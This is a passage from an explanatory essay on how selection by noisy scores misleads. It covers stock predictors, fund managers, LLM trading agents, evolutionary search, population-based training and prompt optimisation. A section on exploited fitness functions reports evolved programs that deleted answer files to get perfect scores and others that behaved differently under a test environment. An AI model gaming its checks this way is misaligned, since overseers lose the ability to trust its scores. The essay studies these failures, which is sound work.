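McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on statistical bias, because some traders will have seen the work before it reached a journal. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of publication. This second drop is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law, since the predictor was real and acting on it weakened it. Fortune (2012) quoted McLean on an earlier version of the paper, which covered 82 characteristics. He explained that investors who trade on a finding push prices closer to what the shares are worth, which removes the profit.

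The drop after publication remained when McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time, such as markets becoming more efficient. Several other patterns also fit their account. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks involved, as did short selling of those with low predicted returns. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as expected if the same investors were now trading on all of them. Returns held up better where the stocks were risky or hard to trade, which would discourage such investors.

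McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell the most for the predictors with the highest original returns. They count this as a sign that investors went after the most profitable predictors first. The winner's curse would produce the same pattern even if no investors had acted on the predictors, so this result is less useful for telling the explanations apart.

The 26% fall is much smaller than the 73% fall for the banks' strategies. One study measures returns and the other Sharpe ratios, but the comparison suggests that published findings usually reflect more than luck. After publication, the average predictor kept about two-fifths of its original return, and McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that the return had disappeared.

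### Hiring and firing fund managers

Investors choosing a fund manager usually have a shorter record to go on than those choosing a trading rule, and know less about what produced it. The classic study, Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), followed US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that closed. Funds with good returns in one year tended to have good returns in the next, but Carhart could explain almost all of this by the funds' costs and the kinds of share they held, especially shares that had recently risen and kept rising. The exception was the worst funds, which kept doing worse than these factors could explain. Past returns were therefore more useful for rejecting the worst funds than for finding the best, as with the forecasters in Aldous's tournament.

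Pension funds employ professionals to choose investment firms. In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) studied the choices of about 3,400 pension plans and similar investors between 1994 and 2003. These investors hired firms that had beaten a benchmark by a large margin, but on average the firms stopped beating it after they were hired. Plans that fired one firm and hired another would have done no better or worse by keeping the firm they fired. Because switching costs money, a plan that switches to a firm with a better record is likely to end up slightly behind.

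Lamont, in *Goodhart's Law of Active Management*, accepts that past returns are mostly luck and asks whether investors could choose managers by something else. One popular alternative is conviction, meaning how far a fund departs from the market index, for example by holding only a few stocks. A manager has to depart from the index to beat it, and some studies have found that funds with more conviction did better, though others dispute this. Lamont argues that the measure would fail even if the studies were right, because if clients hired only managers with ten stocks, every manager would cut down to ten.

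A small test of this came when Scandinavian regulators investigated funds that charged for picking stocks but mostly copied the index. Instead of lowering fees, the managers moved the funds further from the index, and performance got worse.

Holding fewer stocks makes a manager's returns noisier, so it takes longer to discover that the manager has no skill. Suppose a manager picks stocks at random and charges 1% a year, and each stock's return differs from the market's by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 30% a year. With 100 stocks, the fund's return differs from the market's by about 3% in a typical year, and the 1% shortfall reaches two standard errors after 36 years. With ten stocks, the typical difference is 9.5%, and the shortfall takes 360 years to reach two standard errors.

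### How to make a good record without skill

Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can match the returns of any successful manager without knowing how that manager earns them, and has a good chance of keeping this up for years.

The method is to sell insurance against unlikely events. Suppose the manager has $100 million in safe bonds and wants to beat the bonds by 10% this year. The manager sells 110 million options, each of which pays $1 if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain day, with the level chosen so that each option sells for about 9.1 cents. The sale brings in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million. If the market falls below that level, all of this money goes to the buyers and the investors lose everything. Otherwise, the fund keeps the $10 million and the manager reports a 10% gain over bonds.

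To multiply the fund by x in a year, the manager sells options priced at 1 − 1/x. In Foster and Young's model, the chance of having to pay out on them is no higher than the price, so the fund survives the year with a probability of at least 1/x. If the manager aims for a 10% gain every year, the fund's chance of surviving ten years is at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 39%. At 4% a year, it is at least 68%.

An investor who sees only the returns can learn very little from such a record. Suppose that 5 managers in 100 can really beat bonds by 10% every year and that the other 95 all use the trick, each with separate options. After ten years about 37 of the 95 still have a perfect record, so only 12% of the perfect records belong to skilled managers. The usual measures of risk don't help, because the copied returns are as steady as the skilled managers' returns until the crash. A fund that beats bonds by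 exactly 10% every year has a measured volatility of zero. Past volatility predicted later volatility well among the Quantopian algorithms, but it doesn't reflect a loss that hasn't happened yet.

Many hedge funds charge 2% of the money they manage plus 20% of the gains above some benchmark. If bonds return 5%, the skilled manager with a 10% advantage collects about 4.4 cents a year for each dollar invested at the start of that year. The imitator collects the same for as long as the fund lasts, although the fund's expected return is no better than that of bonds, even before fees.

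Foster and Young considered several changes to the fees, such as paying bonuses later, making managers invest their own money, and fining them for losses, but none was enough to drive out the imitators. The later version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, states more generally that no system of pay can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. Investors would also need to see what the manager holds.

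That claim is about what managers can do, not how many do it. Foster and Young cite evidence that many share-based hedge funds have returns resembling those from selling this kind of insurance, but note that this doesn't prove intent. A manager may sincerely mistake a long run without a crash for skill, though the result for investors is the same either way.

### AI trading agents

Since 2023, researchers have built trading agents that give a language model prices and news and let it decide what to buy and sell. Many of the first reports showed large profits, usually from short tests on a few famous stocks. FinMem, one of the best-known agents, was tested on five stocks for six months, and TradingAgents was tested on three stocks for three months.

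Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, on two decades of market data. They first repeated the original six-month test on four stocks. FinMem's reported Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68, but their reruns gave 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Both reruns still did better than holding Tesla, which lost money in those months. On Microsoft, both did worse than holding the stock.

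Next they ran the agents on changing sets of S&P 500 stocks from 2004 to 2024, including companies that later left the market. The table gives average Sharpe ratios for two ways of choosing the stocks.

| Strategy | Stocks picked at random | Stocks that had recently risen |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 |

FinAgent earned the highest yearly return of any method on the rising stocks (14%), but its results were very uneven. Li and colleagues found no significant *alpha*, the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, for either agent. Investors often take alpha as a measure of skill. The agents took too little risk in years when the market rose strongly and too much when it fell.

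The long test should have favoured the agents, because their language models may have read about those years in training. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values to within 1% for dates in its training period, but made far larger errors for later dates. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested whether such memories explain the early profits. It ran five agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o in two half-year periods, one in 2021 and the other in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The market rose by 13–14% in both periods, but all five agents did much worse in the later one.

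This looks like memory, but a single pair of half-years isn't enough to show that it is. Markets differ in more than their total return, and five agents trading the same stocks at the same time can all have a bad half-year. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to comparisons of this kind.

They also looked for ordinary overfitting in 18 published studies, chosen to cover the main types of agent. None corrected its results for the number of versions its designers had tried. In eight of the ten studies with usable dates and real prices, every continuous test lasted less than a year. FinMem's designers chose its attitude to risk by picking the setting that earned the most in the test period itself. Even if three independent settings are all worthless, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over six months.

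*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It covers six language models, from very small to mid-size commercial ones, in the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The agents saw each headline only after it was published. Ignoring publication times can make a losing rule look profitable. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date, as many backtests do, a simple rule that bought or sold on company news gained 0.32% per trade, because evening headlines counted as known at that afternoon's close. With the correct times and trades at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

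None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad types of share accounted for 78% of the result. In 2020 the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% by the end of June, when most of the recovery was over. They lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. They preferred stocks with good news, but removing the news did not measurably lower their returns.

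Wang reports that a simple trend-following rule returned 19% in 2026, while no model averaged more than 8%. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the rule was the best of five that Wang tried. The five together averaged about 4% that year, less than four of the six models did, and in 2022 the trend rule did worse than five of the six.

Ranking models by such returns is unreliable because the records are short. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The alpha of a single run has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need a record of about 23 years for that alpha to equal two standard errors. No current model has nearly that much history after its training cutoff, and *LLMs Don't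 Know What They Know* (2026) warns that short tests after the cutoff may be unable to tell skill from chance. Pooling all 91 runs gives a more precise estimate, an average alpha of −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. As a group, these agents probably had no edge, although one modestly skilled agent among them could easily have gone unnoticed.

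## What does repeated selection do in evolutionary search?

An *evolutionary algorithm* selects repeatedly, whereas an investor who picks a fund selects once and then waits. The algorithm starts with some candidates, such as random robot controllers, makes randomly changed copies of them, scores the copies, keeps the best, and repeats the process with those. The random changes are called *mutations*, and the score that decides which candidates survive or reproduce is their *fitness*. The simplest version keeps a single candidate, the *incumbent*, and replaces it whenever a mutated copy scores at least as well.

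*Population-based training* applies this loop to neural networks. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* to tune *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how a network learns, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Many networks train side by side with different settings. Every so often, the program replaces a network that scores poorly with a copy of a better one, changes the copy's settings at random, and continues training.

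Repetition lets small gains add up, but some kinds of error add up too.

### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have run the same loop for centuries, and their theory predicts how much of each round's gain will last. It splits a measured trait P, such as an animal's weight, into two parts:

P = A + E

A is the sum of the gene effects that a parent can pass on. E is everything else, including food, illness and errors of measurement. If A and E are independent, *heritability* is the share of the variance of P that comes from A:

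heritability = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²)

This is the formula for reliability with genes in place of skill, so the shrinkage argument applies again. Parents who measure some distance above the average have an A that is, on average, only heritability times that distance above it. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so the offspring's A averages out at the mean of the two parents' A. The offspring don't inherit E. Therefore

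response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents average above their whole generation, and the response is how far their offspring average above that same generation. If the parents average 10 points above their generation and heritability is 0.3, the offspring will average 3 points above it.

Suppose a breeder keeps the top 10% of a herd in every generation, and these parents average 10 points above the herd's mean. If their offspring keep 3 of those points and lose the other 7, the next round of selection starts 3 points higher. With normally distributed measurements, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so a 10-point advantage implies a standard deviation of 5.7 points. After ten generations, the herd averages 30 points, or 5.3 standard deviations, above where it began. Only about one in 14 million of the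 original animals would have measured that high, even with luck. Real gains eventually slow because selection uses up the genetic variation.

An algorithm that copies candidates exactly passes on all of their lasting quality, so heritability equals reliability. With mutation, the average offspring is worse than its parent because most random changes do harm. The search makes progress only if the next round of scoring can identify the offspring that are better than their parents.

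### Lucky scores that never expire

Offspring don't inherit the luck in a parent's score, but an algorithm can preserve that luck by storing the score. Suppose every new candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, and each score contains luck with a standard deviation of 1. The program keeps whichever candidate has the higher recorded score and never retests the incumbent. The incumbent's recorded score is then the highest of all thescores so far. On average, it exceeds the incumbent's true quality by 1.5 after nine rounds, 2.5 after 99 and 3.2 after 999. A graph of the best score would look like slow, steady progress, although the candidates haven't improved.

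A lucky record can also make the program reject real improvements. If the incumbent's recorded score is 2.5 above its true quality, a new candidate that is better by 1 needs luck above 1.5 to beat it, which happens only 7% of the time. If the program retested the incumbent in every round, the better candidate would win 76% of the time.

Arnold and Beyer found in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment* that retesting can make the search worse, even though it seems the obvious remedy. They analysed a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function with very many dimensions. Without retesting, the incumbent's score was systematically too good, so few offspring replaced it and the search stood still for long periods. Even so, the average gain per generation was higher than with retesting.

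The example above suggests why. An undeserved record slows the search but makes it very selective. With retesting, a candidate that is truly worse by 1 still wins 24% of the time. Against a stored record of 2.5, it wins about 0.02% of the time, about 300 times less often than the better candidate.

The table applies Arnold and Beyer's formulas to a case where mutation lowers true fitness by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each test also has a standard deviation of 1.

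| Method | Offspring accepted | Average gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 31% | 0.198 |
| Noise, incumbent retested | 39% | 0.028 |
| Noise, incumbent not retested | 5% | 0.033 |

Noise destroys most of the progress either way, but the retesting search also needs two tests per generation instead of one. If the noise is twice as large, the retesting search loses about 0.09 per generation, so it drifts away from the solution. Keeping the old score prevents this, but it interferes with a common rule that makes mutations smaller when few offspring succeed, because successes are now rare for a different reason.

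Antipov and Doerr (2024) proved a stronger result for another standard problem in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. The algorithm looks for a string of n ones, and a string's fitness is the number of ones before its first zero. With probability q, the program scores a copy of the string in which one random digit has flipped. If it retests the incumbent, it can finish in a reasonable time only when q is no more than roughly (ln n)/n², which is about 0.05% for n = 100. If it doesn't, the expected number of steps is at most

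(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

For n = 100 and q = 0.5, this is about 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 when there is no noise.

Retesting fails here because a single flipped digit near the start can make an excellent string look terrible, and a much worse string then replaces it. A falsely high score, which occurs when noise turns the first zero into a one, does less damage because the search recovers once a mutation actually makes that change. With n = 100 and q = 0.5, recovery takes at most 200 steps on average.

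The search recovers from a lucky score only if real improvements can eventually beat it. If luck has a heavy tail, one enormous score could block the search almost forever. Antipov and Doerr also cite an algorithm modelled on foraging ants that essentially could not find shortest routes under noise unless it retested solutions. Since a stored score overstates how good the current best solution is, the final winner still needs a fresh test.

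### Averaging, larger populations and discarded parents

A program can also test every candidate several times and average the results, but then it can test fewer candidates. Suppose it has 1,000 tests per generation and keeps ten parents. Suppose also that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and luck in a single test has a standard deviation of 2.

| Candidates | Tests of each | Average quality of the ten kept |
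|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 250 | 4 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.46 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.25 |

Qian (2018) proved in *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* that a moderate number of tests per candidate can work best. On a noisy form of the string problem, adding tests first cut the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the string, then made it exponential again. Averaging many tests removes luck, but if the average result favours the wrong candidate, the program will choose that candidate almost every time.

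Larger populations help because one lucky score then has less influence on the next generation. According to Arnold and Beyer's *Local Performance of the (μ/μI, λ)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, strategies with several parents often outperform those with one when fitness is noisy. In the strategy they study, each generation starts from the average position of several selected parents. Harmful changes that were selected by luck differ between parents, so averaging partly cancels them.

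This strategy also discards all parents after one generation, so a lucky score can't keep a candidate in the population any longer than that. However, the program may also discard an excellent candidate and fail to find another. The loss is small when candidates are plentiful and scores are unreliable, but large when good candidates are rare and scores are accurate.

### Traits that selection drags along

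Selection changes more than the trait a breeder measures. Many genes affect several traits, so the A for one trait may be correlated with the A for another. When selection raises the first, the second shifts too, in what breeders call a *correlated response*. If each shift is measured in standard deviations of A for its own trait, then

change in second trait = genetic correlation × change in first trait

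If two traits have a correlation of −0.3, a breeder who raises the first by 3 standard deviations also lowers the second by 0.9 standard deviations, even without selecting on it.

Dairy cows are the standard example. The average American cow gave about 6,000 kg more milk a year in 2007 than in 1957, and breeding accounts for a little over half of the increase. Cows with genes for high yield tend to have genes for lower fertility. In New York, the share of cows that conceived at the first insemination fell from about 65% in 1951 to about 40% in 1996. Herds grew and feeding changed over the same years, so breeding explains only part of the fall. But the genetic decline in fertility stopped after American breeders added fertility to their main selection index in 2003.

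A hen's laying record depends on the other hens in her cage. She may lay more eggs because she is healthier, or because she pecks her neighbours away from the food. Suppose that selecting the best layers raises each hen's own output by 2 eggs but lowers the output of each of her cage mates by half an egg. In a cage of nine, every hen gains 2 eggs and loses 8 × 0.5, or 4, so output falls by 2 eggs per hen even though the breeder chose the best layers every time.

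The geneticist William Muir avoided this by selecting whole cages of hens. He housed sisters and half-sisters together and bred from the families whose cages did best. In 1996 he reported that the yearly death rate in the group cages had fallen from 68% in the second generation to 9% in the third, and that eggs per hen had risen from 91 to 237 a year. This improvement is suspiciously fast for one generation of breeding, and conditions may have differed between the years.

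Better evidence comes from a side-by-side comparison of hens with untrimmed beaks in twelve-bird cages. About 20% of Muir's hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 89% of a commercial strain bred for individual performance. The commercial strain came from a company, not from Muir's own breeding programme as popular accounts often say, so the two strains differed in more than the method of selection. Still, the commercial birds did much worse than unselected ones, which fits the idea that selecting individuals had favoured hens that harm their neighbours.

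### Exploited fitness functions

In the henhouse, the fitness measure left out something important. A computer search can exploit a measure far more thoroughly, because it tries huge numbers of candidates without regard to what the programmer meant. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) uses the term *reward hacking* for cases where a search finds an unexpected way to get high fitness without achieving the aim. For example, if a cleaning robot earns a point for each mess it removes, evolution may favour robots that make messes and clean them up.

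In 2018, Joel Lehman and many colleagues collected real cases from evolutionary search. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move across the ground and scored them by their average speed. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over. A tower 10 metres high moves its centre of mass 5 metres sideways as it falls, so in a short trial it can beat a creature that is learning to crawl. Taller towers scored better still, so repeated selection made them taller. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse and settle before the trial began.

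Another search evolved programs and compared their output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores even though they were plainly broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code counted a comparison with a missing file as a perfect match. This raised the fitness of every other program too, so it no longer separated good programs from bad ones.

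Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs that copy themselves, wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied too fast. The test environment had different inputs from the usual one, and the population soon consisted of programs that did not copy themselves there but copied quickly everywhere else. Any mutation that happened to make copying depend on the usual inputs protected its carrier from removal, so this behavior could evolve without any program understanding the test.

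These are anecdotes, and people remember and report the funniest ones, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such failures happen. A surprising score also doesn't always come from an exploit. Researchers testing a system called EC-Star found a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work, and they expected to find a bug in the scoring. They checked every possible input, and the solution was correct. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system applied them.

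### When better scores lead away from the goal

A search can also fail when the fitness function is accurate, free of noise and impossible to cheat. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its fitness is higher the closer it finishes to the exit in a straight line. Only a robot that gets out can have the highest possible fitness. But if a dead end stops 2 metres from the exit, and the real route first leads 8 metres away, robots that enter the dead end outscore those that begin the real route, so the search discards the robots it needs. Researchers call such an objective *deceptive*, and stronger selection makes the problem worse.

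A designer who knows the route to a goal can reward robots for reaching points along it. Woolley and Stanley (2011) point out in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that nobody knows these points beforehand when the goal is ambitious.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's answer was *novelty search*, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something new. In the maze, the program records where each robot finishes. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the k nearest finishing points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots:

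novelty = (1/k) × Σ (distance to each of the k nearest finishing points)

In novelty search, once many robots have finished in a dead end, another robot that finishes there gets little reward, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze. On a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3 of 40.

Novelty search works here because the maze is small and closed, so a robot can reach only a limited number of new places before it finds the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering ever further outside, and novelty search succeeded in only a few per cent of runs, hardly better than the ordinary search. Novelty search also relies on the designer to choose what counts as different. For example, a program that rewarded new wheel movements might produce endless ways of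 spinning on the spot.

Woolley and Stanley looked for the same effect in images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve images by picking the ones they like, and others can continue from the results. One lineage reached a convincing skull in 74 generations, through images that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Woolley and Stanley made each of six images from the site a goal and ran the same evolutionary software with similarity to the goal as fitness. For the simpler images, the search produced much larger and messier networks than the originals. It failed to reproduce the more complex ones.

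The comparison is not entirely fair, because Picbreeder's visitors could stop at anything interesting, while the automated search had to reach goals that Woolley and Stanley picked from what the visitors had already found. Finding some striking image is much easier than finding one particular skull. The experiment still shows that similarity to the goal was a poor guide to the skull, since rewarding similarity gives a search no basis for keeping the doughnut from which the skull evolved.

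### Short-sighted selection in population-based training

Jaderberg and colleagues called population-based training "inherently greedy" because it selects settings by their effect so far. For example, lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's score at once, but a network often ends up better if the rate stays high for much of the training. A network that keeps a high rate therefore scores worse at each comparison and is replaced before the benefit appears.

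In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained groups of 50 networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and let population-based training adjust the learning rate. The method cut the rate almost from the start. New networks that followed the resulting schedules classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. The method also did worse on the images it used for selection (75.8% against 80.5%), so luck in selection does not explain the gap.

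Their remedy divides the networks into several groups. One group selects on the current score, as before. The others select networks by how fast they improve after switching to the next group's settings. This assumes that, of two equally good networks with similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. The remedy raised the test result to 76.5%, which matches the hand-tuned schedule.

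Simulated robots show the same problem over longer training. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trained 32 robot controllers at a time and selected among them after every million steps. They compared this method, population-based training, with random search, which gives each controller random settings, never changes them, and picks the best controller. On the walking task Walker2D, population-based training led by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps. The table gives the scores after a billion steps.

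| Task | Random search | Population-based training | Several selection intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, population-based training gained almost nothing in 950 million further steps. On four of the five tasks, it finished behind a method with no intermediate selection. This was partly because learning rates dropped too early, but population-based training sometimes did worse even when Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the settings and let it copy only weights. Repeated copying makes the controllers too similar, and they can all get stuck in the same mediocre solution, such as running on one leg.

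Copying weights could also help even if the settings stayed fixed. Training is partly random, so one controller may happen to find a good way of moving. Its weights store that way of moving, so every copy inherits it, which is not true of a lucky test score. Some gains that people credit to better settings may therefore come from copying lucky discoveries.

The last column of the table shows Doulazmi and colleagues' remedy. They split the controllers into four groups, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. A controller from a slower group can replace a worse one in a faster group, and both its weights and its settings are copied. When a controller moves from a faster group to a slower one, only its weights are copied, which protects the slower groups from settings that look good only for a short time.

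The best interval between selections varies by task; it was 50 million steps on Humanoid, for example, and 25 million on HalfCheetah. In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five versions of population-based training and found that none was best both when favoring short-term gains helps and when it harms. Versions that used a statistical model to choose new settings tended to favor short-term gains the most.

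*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a method that starts with a short interval and restarts with a longer one whenever progress stalls. After a restart, half the networks keep a shrunken and slightly randomised copy of earlier weights, and the other half start afresh. On average over eight tasks, the method matched or beat the five older versions without extra training.

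Selection may be most useful for rescuing runs that go wrong. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight language models on logic puzzles. They used only 229 puzzles for selection, so luck can shift a score by two or three points. The program therefore changes only models in the bottom quarter. It gives new settings to those clearly behind the best model and replaces only those much further behind.

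When training began with badly chosen settings, the eight models from population-based training averaged 76.4% on 998 held-out puzzles, while eight trained separately averaged 40.9%. With well-chosen settings, the averages were 77.6% and 75.4%. But someone who needs only one model would pick the one with the best selection score, which got 78.1% with population-based training and 78.0% without it.

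## Do programs and prompts evolved by language models perform as well as their scores?

Some newer evolutionary searches replace random mutations with changes written by a language model. The model can suggest a new algorithm in one step, but these searches still use scores to select which candidates to keep. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a model edit a program, runs the new version, and stores it with its score in a database that guides later edits. GEPA improves prompts, the written instructions a model receives with each task. It shows a model some examples that were answered wrong with the current prompt, asks for a better prompt, and returns the prompt with the highest score on a validation set, a fixed group of examples with known answers.

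Selecting programs by score carries little risk when the score measures the whole target exactly. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls a model once per round and broke ten circle-packing records for $28. A separate program can check whether each packing is valid.

Most scores are less complete, and an evolved program can then score better than it performs for three reasons. First, it may have been lucky. A prompt that gets 15 of 16 examples right may do much worse on the next 16. Second, it may be narrowly tuned, so that it is fast on the problem sizes in the test but slow on others. Third, the program may exploit a flaw in the scorer and get points without doing the task. Testing on fresh examples of the same kind reveals luck, but narrow tuning shows up only under new conditions. An exploit usually works on fresh examples too, so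 somebody has to check what the program does.

### Luck with a small set of examples

Hu and Tang measured luck in a simple loop that improves a prompt. The loop starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, a language model is given the current instruction and four examples that were answered wrongly using that instruction, and it writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set that stays the same throughout, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. They also scored instructions on 600 held-out items.

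They fixed five hypotheses in writing before the main runs because their first experiments had only three runs per setting. The main study had eight runs per setting and used small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives averages for greedy acceptance, in percentage points.

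| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 examples | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection examples and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang had predicted that this gap would shrink with more examples. The decrease was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

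Their other predictions were less accurate. They expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions, which it did on TREC but not detectably on GSM8K. They also expected loops with 16 examples to make the model worse on Banking77, as had seemed to happen in the first experiments. The new runs lost 0.6 points on average, but only four of the eight ended below their starting point, so the loss may have been due to chance. The loops' own scores on that task rose by 12.5 points. The last two hypotheses, about stricter acceptance rules, both failed.

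### Why sixteen examples are too few

A comparison between two instructions depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two equally good instructions differ in this way on 16% of examples. With n examples, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.16/n), which is 10 percentage points for 16 examples and 2.5 for 256.

Some of this error comes from luck in the incumbent's score, which affects all four comparisons in a generation equally. In Hu and Tang's runs, this shared luck made up roughly half the variance. With 16 examples, the remaining error, which is separate for each new version, has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. If the true quality of the versions has a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of the comparison between them is 25/(25 + 50), or one third. The highest-scoring of the four is then expected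 to score 8.9 points above their average, but only 3.0 of those points reflect better quality. With 256 examples, the expected lead is 5.5 points, of which 4.9 reflect better quality.

Hu and Tang compared this model with the changes that real loops accepted in their first generation, using a separate pilot study to estimate how much true quality varied. With 16 examples, the measured gains from accepted changes were too high by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. Its errors on single tasks can be large, however. On Banking77, the gains were too high by 12.9 points, but the model predicted 7.0. The model is therefore useful for understanding the average overstatement, but it isn't accurate enough to correct the result of a single run.

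It also applies only to fresh examples. Because the loop reuses its selection set, an incumbent's lucky score can keep better versions from replacing it, as a stored score can in other evolutionary searches. With 16 examples, luck raised the incumbent's score by an average of 13.6 points in the second half of the runs. A new version that is truly 5 points better, but whose score isn't inflated by luck, would therefore look 8.6 points worse. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It is weaker when the new version resembles the incumbent, because the two get many of the same examples right and so share some of the luck.

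The accepted changes fit this explanation. When the incumbent had already won on the same 16 examples, they overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh examples. The evidence that lock-in makes a loop miss real improvements is less clear. In the later generations of runs with 256 examples, only 1.7% of new versions outscored the incumbent, though 16% did better on the held-out items. But most of that 16% were ahead by less than 1.8 points, which 600 items can't reliably distinguish from zero.

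Lock-in may even help. In one early experiment, Hu and Tang drew new selection examples in every generation. Over three runs, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are weak evidence, but Arnold and Beyer also found, in their analysis of noisy searches, that retesting the incumbent can slow progress.

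### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the incumbent, depending on the task and model. It therefore seems sensible to require more than a slightly higher score before replacing the incumbent. Suppose the average new version lowers accuracy by 5 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement error is 10 points. If the errors are independent, the reliability is 0.2. By the shrinkage formula, a version with a measured gain of 20 points has an expected true gain of −5 + 0.2 × 25, or zero, so the loop should reject versions with smaller measured gains. With 256 examples, the measurement error is 2.5 points and the threshold falls to 1.25 points.

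ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a stricter rule that doesn't require knowing how much the versions vary. The loop starts with an imaginary $1 and goes through the examples one at a time, skipping those that both versions get right or both get wrong. On each of the others, it bets half its money that the new version is right, so its money grows by half if it wins and falls by half if it loses. The loop accepts the change if the money reaches $20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

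ZayxShawn tested the betting rule on Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection examples. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known, large improvement. Greedy loops accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh examples. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied from run to run. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Depending on the model, 72% to 100% of these brought no gain on the fresh examples, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting rule accepted almost no changes.

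The guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 worthless changes could still accept five of them on average. The guarantee also assumes a single new version and fresh examples, while Hu and Tang's loops picked the best of four and reused the selection set.

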